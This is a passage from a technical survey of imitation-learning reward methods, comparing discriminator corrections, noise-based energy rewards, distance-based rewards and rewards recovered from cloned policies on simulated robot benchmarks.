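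Luo and colleagues instead designed corrections for both the discriminator and the policy. They proved that training then converges to the ideal outcome if it starts close enough and the settings meet certain conditions. The proof covers only a simplified problem in which each episode lasts one step, so an action cannot affect later states. The policy correction also requires the expert's action probabilities, which the agent is trying to learn. Their practical method, C-GAIL, therefore corrects only the discriminator, by adding a penalty of (k/2)(D − 1/2)² to its loss. This version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step problem.

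The penalty still worked well in experiments. Adding it to DAC with four demonstrations made learning about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. It also reduced the swings in performance by a factor of more than three on Walker2D and about ten on Ant, a four-legged robot. Towards the end of training, the distance between the agent's and the expert's state distributions was less than half that with plain DAC on all five robots tested. The table shows average scores for the original GAIL with and without the penalty.

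| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,408 ± 110 | 3,465 ± 162 | 2,631 ± 19 | 298 ± 1 | 2,631 ± 112 |
| C-GAIL | 2,411 ± 21 | 3,435 ± 50 | 2,636 ± 8 | 298 ± 0 | 2,633 ± 12 |
| GAIL | 2,087 ± 187 | 3,293 ± 239 | 2,579 ± 85 | 295 ± 3 | 2,589 ± 121 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,937 ± 227 | 3,465 ± 151 | 2,830 ± 265 | 298 ± 1 | 2,672 ± 95 |

Except on Ant, GAIL was already within about 5% of the expert, and cloning did at least as well as C-GAIL. C-GAIL mainly improves consistency, since its scores vary much less than GAIL's.

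C-GAIL does not remove the plateau. In a cell that only the agent visits, the best D minimises −ln(1 − D) + (k/2)(D − 1/2)². The frequency of the agent's visits multiplies both terms equally, so it does not affect the best D. That value is 0 for any k up to 2 and about 0.35 for k = 10, the largest value that Luo and colleagues tried. Because the best D is the same in every such cell, a strong penalty raises the plateau but leaves it flat.

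### Positive-unlabeled reward learning

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) connects two opposite failures. A discriminator may score all of the agent's behavior too low because it relies on an irrelevant difference from the demonstrations, such as the lighting in camera images. A reward model trained on examples with known rewards may instead score unfamiliar states too high. Through reinforcement learning, the agent then learns to exploit these errors, earning a high predicted reward without doing the task.

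Their remedy for the discriminator is to stop treating everything the agent does as a failure. A competent agent sometimes succeeds, so its data are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If η is the assumed share of successes, the loss is

η · A + max(−β, U − η · B)

where A is the average of −ln D over the demonstrations, B is the average of −ln(1 − D) over the demonstrations, and U is the average of −ln(1 − D) over the agent's data. U treats all the agent's data as failures, including its successes. Subtracting η · B removes the estimated contribution of the successes, on the assumption that they look like demonstrations. The max, with a small allowance β, stops the subtraction from making the loss ever more negative.

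Where the agent's and the expert's data overlap enough and the max has no effect, the best discriminator is D = ηρ_E/ρ_A. When the agent matches the expert exactly, every pair scores η. But any pair that only the agent produces still scores 0, so the reward remains flat across those pairs.

The max can change this when the discriminator separates the two datasets almost perfectly. B then becomes very large, and training has to make the discriminator less sure about the demonstrations or raise its scores for some of the agent's data. When the agent starts far from the demonstrations, none of its data are successes, so the true η is 0, but a fixed η of 0.5 still pushes some scores up. Xu and Denil note that the loss does not specify which examples should count as successes, so this depends on the network's tendencies. The agent would get a useful slope if scores rose in the cells nearest the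 expert, but they could equally rise in others.

The tests used a simulated walker and two robot-arm tasks: lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking one cube on another. The discriminator worked from camera images. There were 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. All versions did well on the walker. At lifting, plain GAIL failed, and even GAIL with heavily varied training images did worse than the new method, which almost matched the expert. The new method also did much better than GAIL at stacking, though it fell short of the best possible performance.

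Testing the discriminators on demonstrations they had not trained on helps explain the difference. GAIL's discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations correctly but increasingly misclassified the new ones, while Xu and Denil's classified both correctly. In the lifting task, an η of 0.5 worked best. A lower value made the discriminator classify everything as a failure, and a higher value made it classify everything as a success. The right value should also rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed.

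For reward models, they trained a similar classifier to recognise states that resemble the examples with known rewards. The agent receives the predicted reward where the classifier outputs more than 0.5, and 0 elsewhere. Without this filter, the walker earned reward by holding a walking pose without moving. The arm dropped the object but kept earning reward while its gripper was out of the camera's view, and in the stacking task it blocked the camera's view of the cubes. With the filter, agents lifted objects about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and learned to stack cubes.

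The filter gives unfamiliar states no reward, which stops the agent from exploiting them. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the agent starts among familiar states. When the agent starts far from them, the filter creates the kind of plateau that a learned reward was supposed to remove.

Later results for the discriminator version are mixed. Blondé and colleagues reimplemented it for their simulated robots, and it failed to learn expert-like behaviour on any of them. On Hopper it stalled at a score of about 1,000, which Kostrikov and colleagues had reached with an untrained discriminator whose rewards merely encouraged the robot to stay upright. But Xu and Denil designed the method for camera images, which Blondé and colleagues did not use. Orsini and colleagues found that it worked better than the other limits on their two tasks with human demonstrations, so it may help most when the demonstrations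 have irrelevant features that a discriminator can rely on.

### Energy rewards from noisy demonstrations

All of these methods train a classifier against the agent's own data. Arjovsky and Bottou suggested another way to close the gap between two datasets, which is to add enough noise to make them overlap. A discriminator trained on the noisy data will then have a useful slope (summarised in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2023). NEAR, Diwan and colleagues' method, needs no discriminator and learns its reward entirely from noisy copies of the demonstrations, before the agent starts to practise.

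NEAR takes a recorded movement x, which consists of a state and the next state, and adds random noise of size σ to produce a copy x′. A neural network e learns a single number for each copy, called its energy, which should be higher for movements closer to the demonstrations. (Energy usually has the opposite sign.) The training loss, known as denoising score matching, measures the difference between the slope of e at x′ and

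(x − x′)/σ²

This target points from the noisy copy back to the original. After training on many copies, the network has a slope that leads towards the demonstrations wherever the noise placed enough samples. The agent's reward is then the energy of its movements.

The corridor shows why the noise must be wide. If cell 0 is the only demonstrated state and we ignore actions and next states, noise with a standard deviation of 200 cells gives an ideal energy of −d²/(2 × 200²), plus a constant, at distance d. Its slope at cell 500 is 0.0125 per cell, and with γ = 0.99 the odds of stepping towards the demonstration are about 7 to 1. About one noisy copy in 160 lands at cell 500 or beyond, so the network has some data there even though neither the expert nor the agent has visited. With a standard deviation of 50, cell 500 is ten standard deviations away, so practically no copies land there and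 the network has to extrapolate.

The reward also stays fixed while the agent trains, so the agent's visits cannot erase a useful slope in the reward, as they can when a discriminator supplies it.

When there are many demonstrated states, wide noise can create a reward that leads the agent off the expert's route. Far from the demonstrations, the reward slopes towards a weighted average of the demonstrated states that a noisy copy could have come from. With very wide noise, this average is roughly the centre of all the recordings. If the expert followed an L-shaped route, that centre lies inside the bend, off the route.

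NEAR is therefore meant to start with wide noise and narrow it as the agent improves. Diwan and colleagues used 50 noise sizes, from 20 down to 0.01. At each size, NEAR records the average reward over the first few policy updates as a baseline. If the recent average rises above the baseline by a set percentage, NEAR switches to the next narrower size, and if it falls below the baseline by the same percentage, NEAR returns to the previous wider size.

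In the version they built, however, the reward at every noise size comes from the same network, with its output divided by σ. Switching to the next size makes the reward about 17% steeper but does not change which movements score higher. The reward then passes through a curve that limits its range, so the change in steepness can still affect learning, but it cannot correct a slope that leads to the wrong place.

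Tests of NEAR's switching rule fit this. On walking and running, NEAR did about as well with one fixed noise size as with switching. On a crane pose, in which the humanoid balances on one leg, switching reduced the average error from 1.38 to 0.94 metres, although results with the fixed size varied widely between training runs. At the narrower sizes, the reward often dropped just after a switch, which made training less predictable.

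Diwan and colleagues illustrate the difference between NEAR and AMP with a small maze. The expert's recordings follow an L-shaped route to a goal, and the agent starts near the top of the L. At several points in training, they plotted the reward for moving from one position to each position within reach. NEAR's reward was smooth and stayed the same throughout, while AMP's was uneven and changed as the discriminator retrained. The plots show the rewards an agent would receive under each method, but they do not compare how well the agents learned the route.

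Diwan and colleagues prove in an appendix that the learned energy is smooth in the region the noisy copies cover, assuming the network is large enough to represent the ideal function. They do not show that training finds that function. They acknowledge that covering the whole space would require infinitely wide noise, but argue that a finite amount is enough if it covers everything the worst policy might do. The designer has to choose that amount for each dataset. As with the gradient penalty, smoothness alone does not guarantee that the reward rises towards the demonstrations.

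### NEAR against AMP on a simulated humanoid

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on six movements from motion-capture recordings, with five training runs for each method. A gradient penalty smoothed the AMP discriminator. In the table, pose error is the average distance in metres between the humanoid's body parts and the expert's, after matching the timing of their movements. A smoothness score closer to the expert's is better.

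| Movement (recordings) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
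| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

AMP had lower pose error on four of the six movements and tied with NEAR on walking. NEAR's small lead on running is well within the variation between runs. NEAR came closer to the expert's smoothness on four movements. Its pose error was worst relative to AMP's on the two movements with only one recording. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to learn where the expert's data lie, which is difficult with so few examples, while AMP only has to tell two datasets apart.

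They also combined each learned reward with a hand-written reward for reaching a target. NEAR scored higher on the target task when walking (2.75 against 2.23) and when running (1.74 against −0.15), but slightly lower when the humanoid also had to punch the target (3.60 against 3.85). Training took somewhat longer with NEAR, for example 25 minutes against 18 for walking.

NEAR thus roughly matches adversarial training while keeping its reward fixed, which is a good result for a reward that never uses the agent's data. The result is also hard to explain, because in theory perfect discrimination should have hurt AMP more. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the constant change in the agent's behaviour may reduce this harm, but they leave the question open.

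The experiments did not test NEAR from starting poses far from the demonstrations. Every training episode began at a random pose from the expert's recordings and ended if the humanoid fell, so the agent had little chance to move far from the demonstrations. Starting the humanoid on the ground, with only recordings of walking to imitate, would test whether the reward learned with the widest noise would lead it to stand up.

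## Rewards computed from distance to the demonstrations

NEAR's reward stays fixed during training because it comes from the demonstrations alone. Other methods get a fixed reward more simply, by measuring how far a state and action are from the recorded ones and giving less reward for larger distances. The agent then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with no discriminator to retrain. When the agent starts far from the demonstrations, the outcome depends on how the designer measures distance and how quickly the reward falls as distance grows.

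### Prediction error as a measure of unfamiliarity

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, proposed a method (RED) that uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, so it turns each state-action pair into an arbitrary list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers, but trains only on the expert's pairs. It becomes accurate on them and usually stays inaccurate elsewhere, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a pair is. The reward is

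r(s, a) = exp(−σ × error²)

where σ is a constant that the designer sets so that most expert pairs earn close to 1. Suppose σ = 10 and a typical expert pair has a squared error of 0.01. That pair earns 0.90. Two unfamiliar pairs with squared errors of 1 and 2 earn 0.00005 and 0.000000002, so the agent can hardly tell them apart.

RED estimates the expert's support, the set of state-action pairs that the expert could produce. An exact estimate would give a reward of 1 inside this set and 0 outside it. Wang and colleagues point out that such a reward is unlikely to work with continuous actions, because the agent will almost never find the right action by chance and all the others look equally bad. Like a perfect discriminator, an exact estimate would give the agent no slope to follow. They therefore rely on the estimate being inexact, so that actions close to the expert's earn some reward.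 If the expert acted so randomly that its support covered every state and action, the reward would be flat everywhere given unlimited data, but they argue that cloning would succeed with that much data anyway.

With four full recordings per task, RED matched GAIL on Hopper (3,626 against 3,614), and its results on Walker2D varied much less between test runs. In a driving game with a single human demonstration, RED drove an average distance of 4,825 before a collision, compared with 795 for GAIL. The full track was 7,485 long. Every method in that game started from a cloned policy, and RED had an extra penalty for ending an episode in an unfamiliar state.

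RED also had to start from a cloned policy on HalfCheetah and Ant, whereas GAIL learned both tasks from a random one. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages exploration. A random policy soon takes a robot into states unlike the expert's, so RED's weakness could well be worse when the robot starts far from the demonstrations.

RED's reward is fragile even close to the demonstrations. In a follow-up paper, *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues kept only one in every 20 recorded steps, and RED's score on Hopper fell to 1,057, while GAIL reached 3,827. They then multiplied RED's reward by a discriminator's score, which gave the best results on most of their tasks. But far from the expert both factors are close to zero, so their product is even flatter. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because neither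 score is reliable there.

### Matching the agent's steps to the expert's

RED can give as much reward for repeating one demonstrated step as for completing the whole demonstration. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by letting the agent use each expert step only once. Its method, PWIL, is based on the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each of the agent's steps is a small pile of earth and each of the expert's steps is a hole, this distance is the least work needed to move all the earth into the holes.

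Finding the plan with the smallest total distance requires the agent's whole episode, so an exact reward would arrive only at the end. PWIL instead matches each step, as it happens, to the nearest expert step not yet matched, which can give a larger total. Suppose the expert's steps are at positions 0 and 4, and the agent visits position 3 and then 5. PWIL matches 3 to 4 and 5 to 0, for a total of 6, but matching 3 to 0 and 5 to 4 gives a total of 4. In Dadashi and colleagues' experiments, PWIL's total was close to the smallest possible.

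The reward for most of their tasks was

r = 5 · exp(−5 × distance / √n)

where n is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and the distance along each dimension is relative to how much the expert's data vary. Hopper has 14 dimensions, so a step at a distance of 1 earns 1.3 and a step at a distance of 5 earns 0.006.

The reward formula is fixed, but the same state can earn different rewards depending on which expert steps the agent has already used. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, treats this dependence on history as the tradeoff for avoiding adversarial training.

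In the corridor, matching each agent step to an unused expert step can stop the agent's reward from rising as it walks towards the expert's route. Suppose the expert starts at cell 0 and moves one cell per step away from the agent for 1,000 steps, and the agent's episode is equally long. The agent starts at cell 500 and walks towards the route. Its first step uses up cell 0 and each later step uses up the next cell, so the nearest unused cell moves away as fast as the agent approaches. The distance stays at 500 for the whole episode. If the agent walked away instead, the distance would grow by two cells per step. The agent therefore still earns more by walking towards the route than away from it.

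From ordinary starts, PWIL beat DAC on four of six simulated robots and was the first method to make the humanoid run consistently with one demonstration. It also learned to open a door from camera images, although the door's position changed in every episode. Removing the rule that each expert step counts only once significantly lowered scores on Ant, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. PWIL also began with the expert's data in its buffer, labeled with the maximum reward, much as SQIL does. Leaving this data out hurt performance on Walker2D and Ant.

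### How fast the reward should fall

Both RED and PWIL turn distance into reward with an exponential. The table compares three functions of a distance x.

| Distance x | exp(−x²) | exp(−x) | −log(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.14 | −1.10 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.050 | −1.39 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | −2.40 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | −4.62 |

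The exponentials soon become flat. The logarithm falls more and more slowly but never levels off, and at x = 100 it still changes by about 0.01 per unit.

Suppose x is the number of cells between the agent and cell 0, with γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 1. At cell 500, both exponentials give odds of about 1.01 to 1 for stepping towards the region, which is no better than SQIL. The logarithm gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, and the agent can learn this preference before it finds cell 0, as it can with a DSAC reward that increases towards the region.

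Stretching the exponential by measuring x in hundreds of cells helps a little, since exp(−x) then gives odds of 1.07 to 1 at cell 500. However, the reward then falls by only 1% over the first cell outside the region, so the agent has less reason to copy the expert precisely. The logarithm is steep near the demonstrations and shallow far away.

Like other negative rewards, this one encourages the agent to end the episode early unless the absorbing state also earns a suitable negative reward. An agent at cell 500 receives −6.2 if it ends the episode immediately, but a discounted total of about −600 if it walks to the region.

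Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, provide evidence on the choice of scale. They work on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a stored dataset and never practises. SEABO gives each stored transition a reward based on its distance d to the nearest transition in a single expert recording:

r = exp(−0.5 × d / number of action dimensions)

Replacing the 0.5 with values from 0.1 to 5 lowered performance at both ends of the range. With a good value, one offline algorithm reached a total score of 713 across nine datasets of simulated robots using SEABO's reward, compared with 692 using the true reward and 626 using PWIL's. A second algorithm reached 724 with SEABO's reward and 372 with SQIL's.

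PWIL needed a rule against reusing expert steps, but SEABO has none. An offline agent may need such a rule less because its training keeps it close to behaviour in the dataset, which limits its chances to collect reward by repeating one good step.

### Near in space but far in steps

A reward that falls at the right rate can still lead the agent to the wrong place. Suppose the corridor is folded in half, with 200 cells out and 200 back, so that cell 400, a dead end, is next to cell 0 with a wall between them. An agent at cell 300 is 100 cells from cell 0 in a straight line. A step along the corridor towards the demonstrations increases that distance and a step away reduces it, so a reward based on straight-line distance would lead the agent to the dead end.

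With −log(1 + x) as the reward, the agent goes to the dead end and stays there. Waiting there, one cell from the expert but on the wrong side of the wall, gives a discounted total of −69, while walking all the way round gives about −380. More exploration would not help, because waiting is the best policy for this reward. An exponential reward has the same problem.

A useful distance should reflect how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, but a formula applied to raw numbers reflects only how similar the two states look. The formula's result also depends on the units used for each dimension. When Dadashi and colleagues stopped scaling each dimension by the expert's variation, PWIL performed significantly worse on every robot except Hopper.

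A simple distance can work even in a maze with walls. Lyu and colleagues also tested SEABO on stored runs of a four-legged robot in six maze datasets, where it scored a total of 401, compared with 378 for the true reward. Perhaps the expert's route covered enough of each maze that few places were near it only through a wall. But these mazes were not chosen to test the difference between the two kinds of distance.

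### Comparing short stretches of behaviour

Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, try to learn a better distance. Their method (TGE) is also offline. It has one recording of an expert's states, without the actions, and a large dataset of mostly worse behaviour. It calculates rewards as follows:

1. A diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise from corrupted data, trains on 32-step segments of the large dataset.
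2. The first half of this network, the encoder, converts any segment into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding. TGE blanks out the actions first, because the expert's are missing, and scales every embedding to a length of 1.
3. For each state in the large dataset, TGE encodes the segment that starts there and finds the ten closest expert embeddings.
4. The reward is the average of −log(1 + d) over these ten, where d is the distance between embeddings.

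An offline algorithm then trains on the dataset with these rewards, after rescaling them. The rewards never change during this training.

The logarithm comes from a way of estimating probability density. If the nearest expert point is at distance d in a space with k dimensions, the expert's density there is roughly proportional to 1/dᵏ. The log of the density is then −k · log d plus a constant, so an agent that maximises −log d on average seeks out states where the expert's density is high. Qu and colleagues add 1 inside the logarithm to keep the reward finite at d = 0. The reward then matches the log density less closely near the expert's points, because log(1 + d) is close to d when d is small.

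Their case for TGE rests on what happens when the dataset contains little or no expert behaviour. Many offline methods estimate the ratio

w(s) = expert's density at s / dataset's density at s

and give more weight to states where it is high. For a stored state that the expert never visited, w is 0, however close that state is to the expert's route. This is the perfect discriminator's plateau again, since D* = w/(1 + w) when both datasets count equally. A distance still ranks such states.

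Qu and colleagues tested this with datasets that contained no expert runs. One came from a mediocre policy, and the other mixed that policy's data with random behaviour. They compared TGE with SMODICE, PW-DICE, DILO and IOSTOM, four methods that match the expert's distribution of states. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to a standard reference expert.

| Robot and data | SMODICE | PW-DICE | DILO | IOSTOM | TGE | Expert |
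|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre | 56.2 | 65.8 | 48.7 | 59.5 | 67.9 | 111.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre | 42.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 48.0 | 88.8 |
| Walker2D, mediocre | 71.3 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 106.9 |
| Ant, mediocre | 88.9 | 94.9 | 90.1 | 100.1 | 124.1 | 130.8 |
| Hopper, mixed | 54.9 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 48.2 | 65.3 | 111.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 16.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 44.2 | 88.8 |
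| Walker2D, mixed | 78.9 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 45.1 | 79.1 | 106.9 |
| Ant, mixed | 89.9 | 87.0 | 98.7 | 92.9 | 106.3 | 130.8 |

TGE had the highest average score in every row, by a wide margin on HalfCheetah with mixed data. It still scored far below the expert on everything except Ant. An offline agent can choose the best behaviour in its dataset, but a better reward cannot add behaviour that the dataset lacks.

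A second comparison kept the offline algorithm the same and changed only the reward. The alternatives were a uniform reward (which carries no information about the expert), distance between raw states, SEABO, and distance between embeddings from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses segments and reconstructs them. The table gives averages over the four robots.

| Dataset | Uniform | Raw states | SEABO | VAE | TGE |
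|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre, no expert runs | 68.0 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 81.1 |
| Random, plus 30 expert runs | 35.9 | 93.3 | 87.6 | 100.3 | 98.9 |
| Mediocre, plus 30 expert runs | 78.3 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 103.3 | 106.8 |

On the mediocre data, the uniform reward averaged 68.0, higher than three of the four density-matching methods. Much of TGE's lead over them on this data must therefore come from its offline algorithm, ReBRAC, which also copies actions from the dataset. TGE's reward adds another 13 points. The uniform average in the last row may be too high, since its HalfCheetah score and error are identical to those for raw states in another setting.

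The two learned embeddings did best, and about equally well, once the dataset contained some expert runs. Encoding whole segments therefore seems to matter more than using a diffusion model to encode them. Qu and colleagues found that encoding one step at a time made the agent much worse, and that longer segments helped up to a point. The same position can occur when a robot is speeding up or when it is about to fall, and a segment can show which is happening.

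TGE's version of ReBRAC also copies high-reward actions more strongly than others. This raised the score on one door-opening dataset from 58 to 101, so some of TGE's success comes from selective cloning rather than planning towards reward.

### What the logarithm did in TGE

Qu and colleagues found that the logarithm worked better than a Gaussian function of distance, such as exp(−d²). The logarithm's long tail does not explain this, because TGE's distances are too small to reach it. TGE's embeddings have length 1, so two of them are at most 2 apart, and −log(1 + d) always lies between 0 and −1.10.

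Within this range, the functions differ mainly close to the expert. At d = 0.1, the logarithm has a slope of 0.91 and exp(−d²) a slope of 0.20. At d = 1.41, the slopes are 0.41 and 0.38. With the Gaussian, the expert's reported rewards were bunched near 1 and those of worse behaviour were close by, as expected from a curve that is flat at the top. The experiment therefore supports using the logarithm to distinguish good behaviour from slightly worse behaviour, but it provides little evidence about states far from the demonstrations.

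Scaling the embeddings to unit length could create a plateau in the reward. In 256 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost at right angles, which puts the scaled embeddings about 1.41 apart. If the encoder gave unfamiliar behaviour nearly random directions, almost all of it would be about equally far from the expert, and no function of distance could make the reward rise as the agent's behaviour improved. TGE avoids this only where its encoder has learned a meaningful arrangement, which requires the stored dataset to cover the states between the agent and the expert.

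TGE's worst result shows how a learned distance can be misleading. On another door-opening dataset, which contained runs from a cloned policy, TGE scored 11 and DILO scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that the embedding may capture the stage of the task better than whether the attempt is succeeding. A hand that has just missed the handle looks much like one that is about to grasp it. Like the two sides of the wall, these states are close together but far apart in how much the agent still has to do. Rewards based on progress are meant to estimate that remaining distance directly.

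### Lowering the reward on purpose

A reward that strongly draws an offline agent through unfamiliar states can be dangerous. The agent cannot try an action to check its estimated value, so one overestimate can lead it to states it has no data about. Many offline methods are therefore pessimistic. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023) introduced PW-DICE, whose objective has two extra terms that encourage the agent to stay within the dataset.

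Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, build this caution into the reward. They start from the successor representation, which describes a state and action by what tends to follow them. If φ(s, a) is a list of features, the successor representation M satisfies a Bellman equation:

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · E[M(s′, a′)]

Each entry of M is the discounted sum of one feature over the rest of the expert's behaviour. The reward is the norm of M, which Azad and colleagues treat as a rough count of how often the expert visits that state and action. A network learns M from the demonstrations alone, so its outputs could be much too high for states and actions outside them.

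To bring them down, SR-Reward adds random noise to the expert's states and actions and trains the network to give these noisy copies less reward. The target for a copy is the original's reward multiplied by

exp(−distance / σ²)

where the distance is between the features and actions of the two. For tasks with a simulated hand, σ was 0.3. A copy at a distance of 0.1 should therefore earn 33% of the original reward, and one at 0.5 only 0.4%.

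SR-Reward resembles NEAR, which also learns from noisy demonstrations. In both methods, the reward increases towards the expert in the region covered by the noisy copies, so SR-Reward can guide an agent back from a small error. However, SR-Reward works over a shorter range than NEAR. Its noise in the hand tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1, and its reward drops so quickly with distance that it would be nearly flat far from the demonstrations, even if the network learned its targets perfectly.

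In offline tests the cautious reward worked well. With one offline algorithm, agents trained on it scored slightly below those trained on the true reward on three of four simulated robots, and further below on the fourth, Walker2D (74 against 84). On the hand tasks they sometimes did much better. At opening a door they scored 104, compared with 78 for agents trained on the true reward and 77 for cloning. The true rewards for the hand tasks are complicated hand-written formulas, which may be hard to learn from. The datasets for two harder robot-arm tasks had no rewards. There, agents trained on SR-Reward scored 71 at stacking cubes and 52 at turning a tap, compared with 51 and 20 for cloning.

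The noisy copies helped most on the harder arm tasks. Azad and colleagues also tried a reward that fell linearly with distance, which did worse than the exponential, especially at stacking cubes. A linear reward keeps its slope far from the demonstrations, so it suits agents that start there, but in this case it was worse for precise work near them.

The SR-Reward paper warns against using its reward for agents that explore. The noise corrects the network only near the demonstrations, so further away the reward may still be too high and mislead the agent. An agent that starts far from the demonstrations would face this risk from its first step.

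### Adding the agent's data to RED

Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, argue that RED fails in practice because it learns only from examples of good behaviour and finishes learning before the agent starts. Their method (NGT) keeps the random network but trains the predictor on both kinds of data. If h is the prediction error, NGT minimises

(average of h over expert data) − (average of h over agent data)

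The predictor thus becomes accurate on the expert's pairs and deliberately inaccurate on the agent's. The reward is exp(−h).

Without a limit, h could grow indefinitely on the agent's data. In theory, NGT therefore restricts the steepness of h to at most 1. The largest possible gap between the two averages is then the earth mover's distance, which PWIL approximates by matching steps. In practice, spectral normalisation roughly controls the steepness. Two of the researchers had earlier found a gradient penalty essential for methods like DAC, but NGT did not need one.

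Suppose the agent's data cover cells 300 to 500 of the corridor and one cell counts as one unit. A perfect discriminator gives all these cells the same score. Under this restriction, however, the best h rises by 1 with every cell from the expert's region to cell 500, because any flat stretch would make the gap smaller. NGT's error therefore distinguishes cells nearer the expert from those farther away, even where a perfect discriminator cannot. But the exponential nearly removes this difference from the reward, since exp(−300) and exp(−500) are both practically zero. NGT adjusts the scale of its rewards during training, which may preserve some of the difference. A reward of −h would keep all of it, but negative rewards bias the agent towards ending the episode.

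NGT also gives up RED's fixed reward, because the predictor retrains as the agent's behaviour changes.

On standard simulated robots, NGT reached the expert's level and did better overall than RED, PWIL, DAC and several other methods. It learned to control the humanoid from as few as 20 recorded transitions, although the humanoid required a more elaborate error measure than the other robots. A more conventional adversarial method that also estimates the earth mover's distance did worse, so the improvement cannot come entirely from the choice of distance. Blondé and colleagues gave each test episode a new random seed to prevent memorisation, but did not start the robots in states far from the demonstrations.

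## Rewards read off a cloned policy

The quality of a distance-based reward depends on its measure of distance. Cloning can avoid the need to choose one. A cloned policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. Under the exp(Q) rule, these probabilities correspond to Q-values, which imply a reward.

### From a policy back to a reward

The implied reward is the one from regularised cloning, and its formula is known as the inverse soft Bellman equation:

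R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Suppose that in a demonstrated state, Q is 50.5 for the expert's action and 48 for the only alternative, and both actions lead to states worth 50. With γ = 0.99, the implied reward is 1 for the expert's action and −1.5 for the alternative.

These numbers are only one of many sets of rewards consistent with the policy, because a policy fixes only the differences between Q-values within a state. If both Q-values rose by 10, the policy would stay the same, but both implied rewards would rise by 10 and the reward for any step into this state would fall by 9.9. For an agent that passes through the state, the later gain is worth 9.9 after discounting, so the two changes cancel. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of reward shaping never changes which policy is best.

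Cloning leaves even these differences arbitrary in unseen states. At cell 500 of the corridor, a network might return Q = 5 for both actions, with V = 8 for cell 499 and V = 2 for cell 501. The implied reward is −2.9 for a step towards the demonstrations and +3.0 for a step away. An agent that solved the Bellman equation exactly would recover the original Q-values and choose between the actions at random, but one that used a lower discount rate or had not finished learning would tend to follow the false rewards away from the demonstrations.

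### IQ-Learn

GAIL alternates between a discriminator and a policy because it has to find a reward and a policy at the same time. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, pointed out that a single Q-function supplies both. The inverse soft Bellman equation gives the reward, and the exp(Q) rule gives the best policy for it. The search for a policy drops out, and training only has to find the Q that maximises

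(average over expert data of R − R²/(4c)) − (1 − γ) · (average of V(s₀))

where R is the implied reward, c is a constant and s₀ is a starting state. The first average rises with the reward for the expert's steps, up to R = 2c, and the last term lowers the value of the starting states. If Q can take any value in each state, the objective has a single maximum. The method adds fewer than 15 lines to an existing soft Q-learning program.

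In 2021, with one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and less than 400 for both GAIL and DAC. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 320 on Breakout, compared with 376 for the expert.

In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) found IQ-Learn unstable on the humanoid, even with the original code. To reproduce its results with few demonstrations, they had to lower the values of the expert's states rather than those of the starting states, as that code does. LS-IQ later derived this kind of regularisation from theory. Watson et al. also dispute that IQ-Learn avoids adversarial training, because its objective still comes from a game between a reward and a policy.

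Garg and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. The correlation was 0.99 on Hopper and on a pole-balancing task, 0.92 on Lunar Lander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL's reward and 0.72 for SQIL's. But the Hopper comparison used totals over whole episodes, and a reward that only counted the steps before a fall would probably also correlate well with the true total. A high correlation is also little evidence that the reward is accurate in states that neither the expert nor the trained agent visits. Garg and colleagues add that the recovered reward depends on how the environment works, so it does not transfer easily to a different environment.

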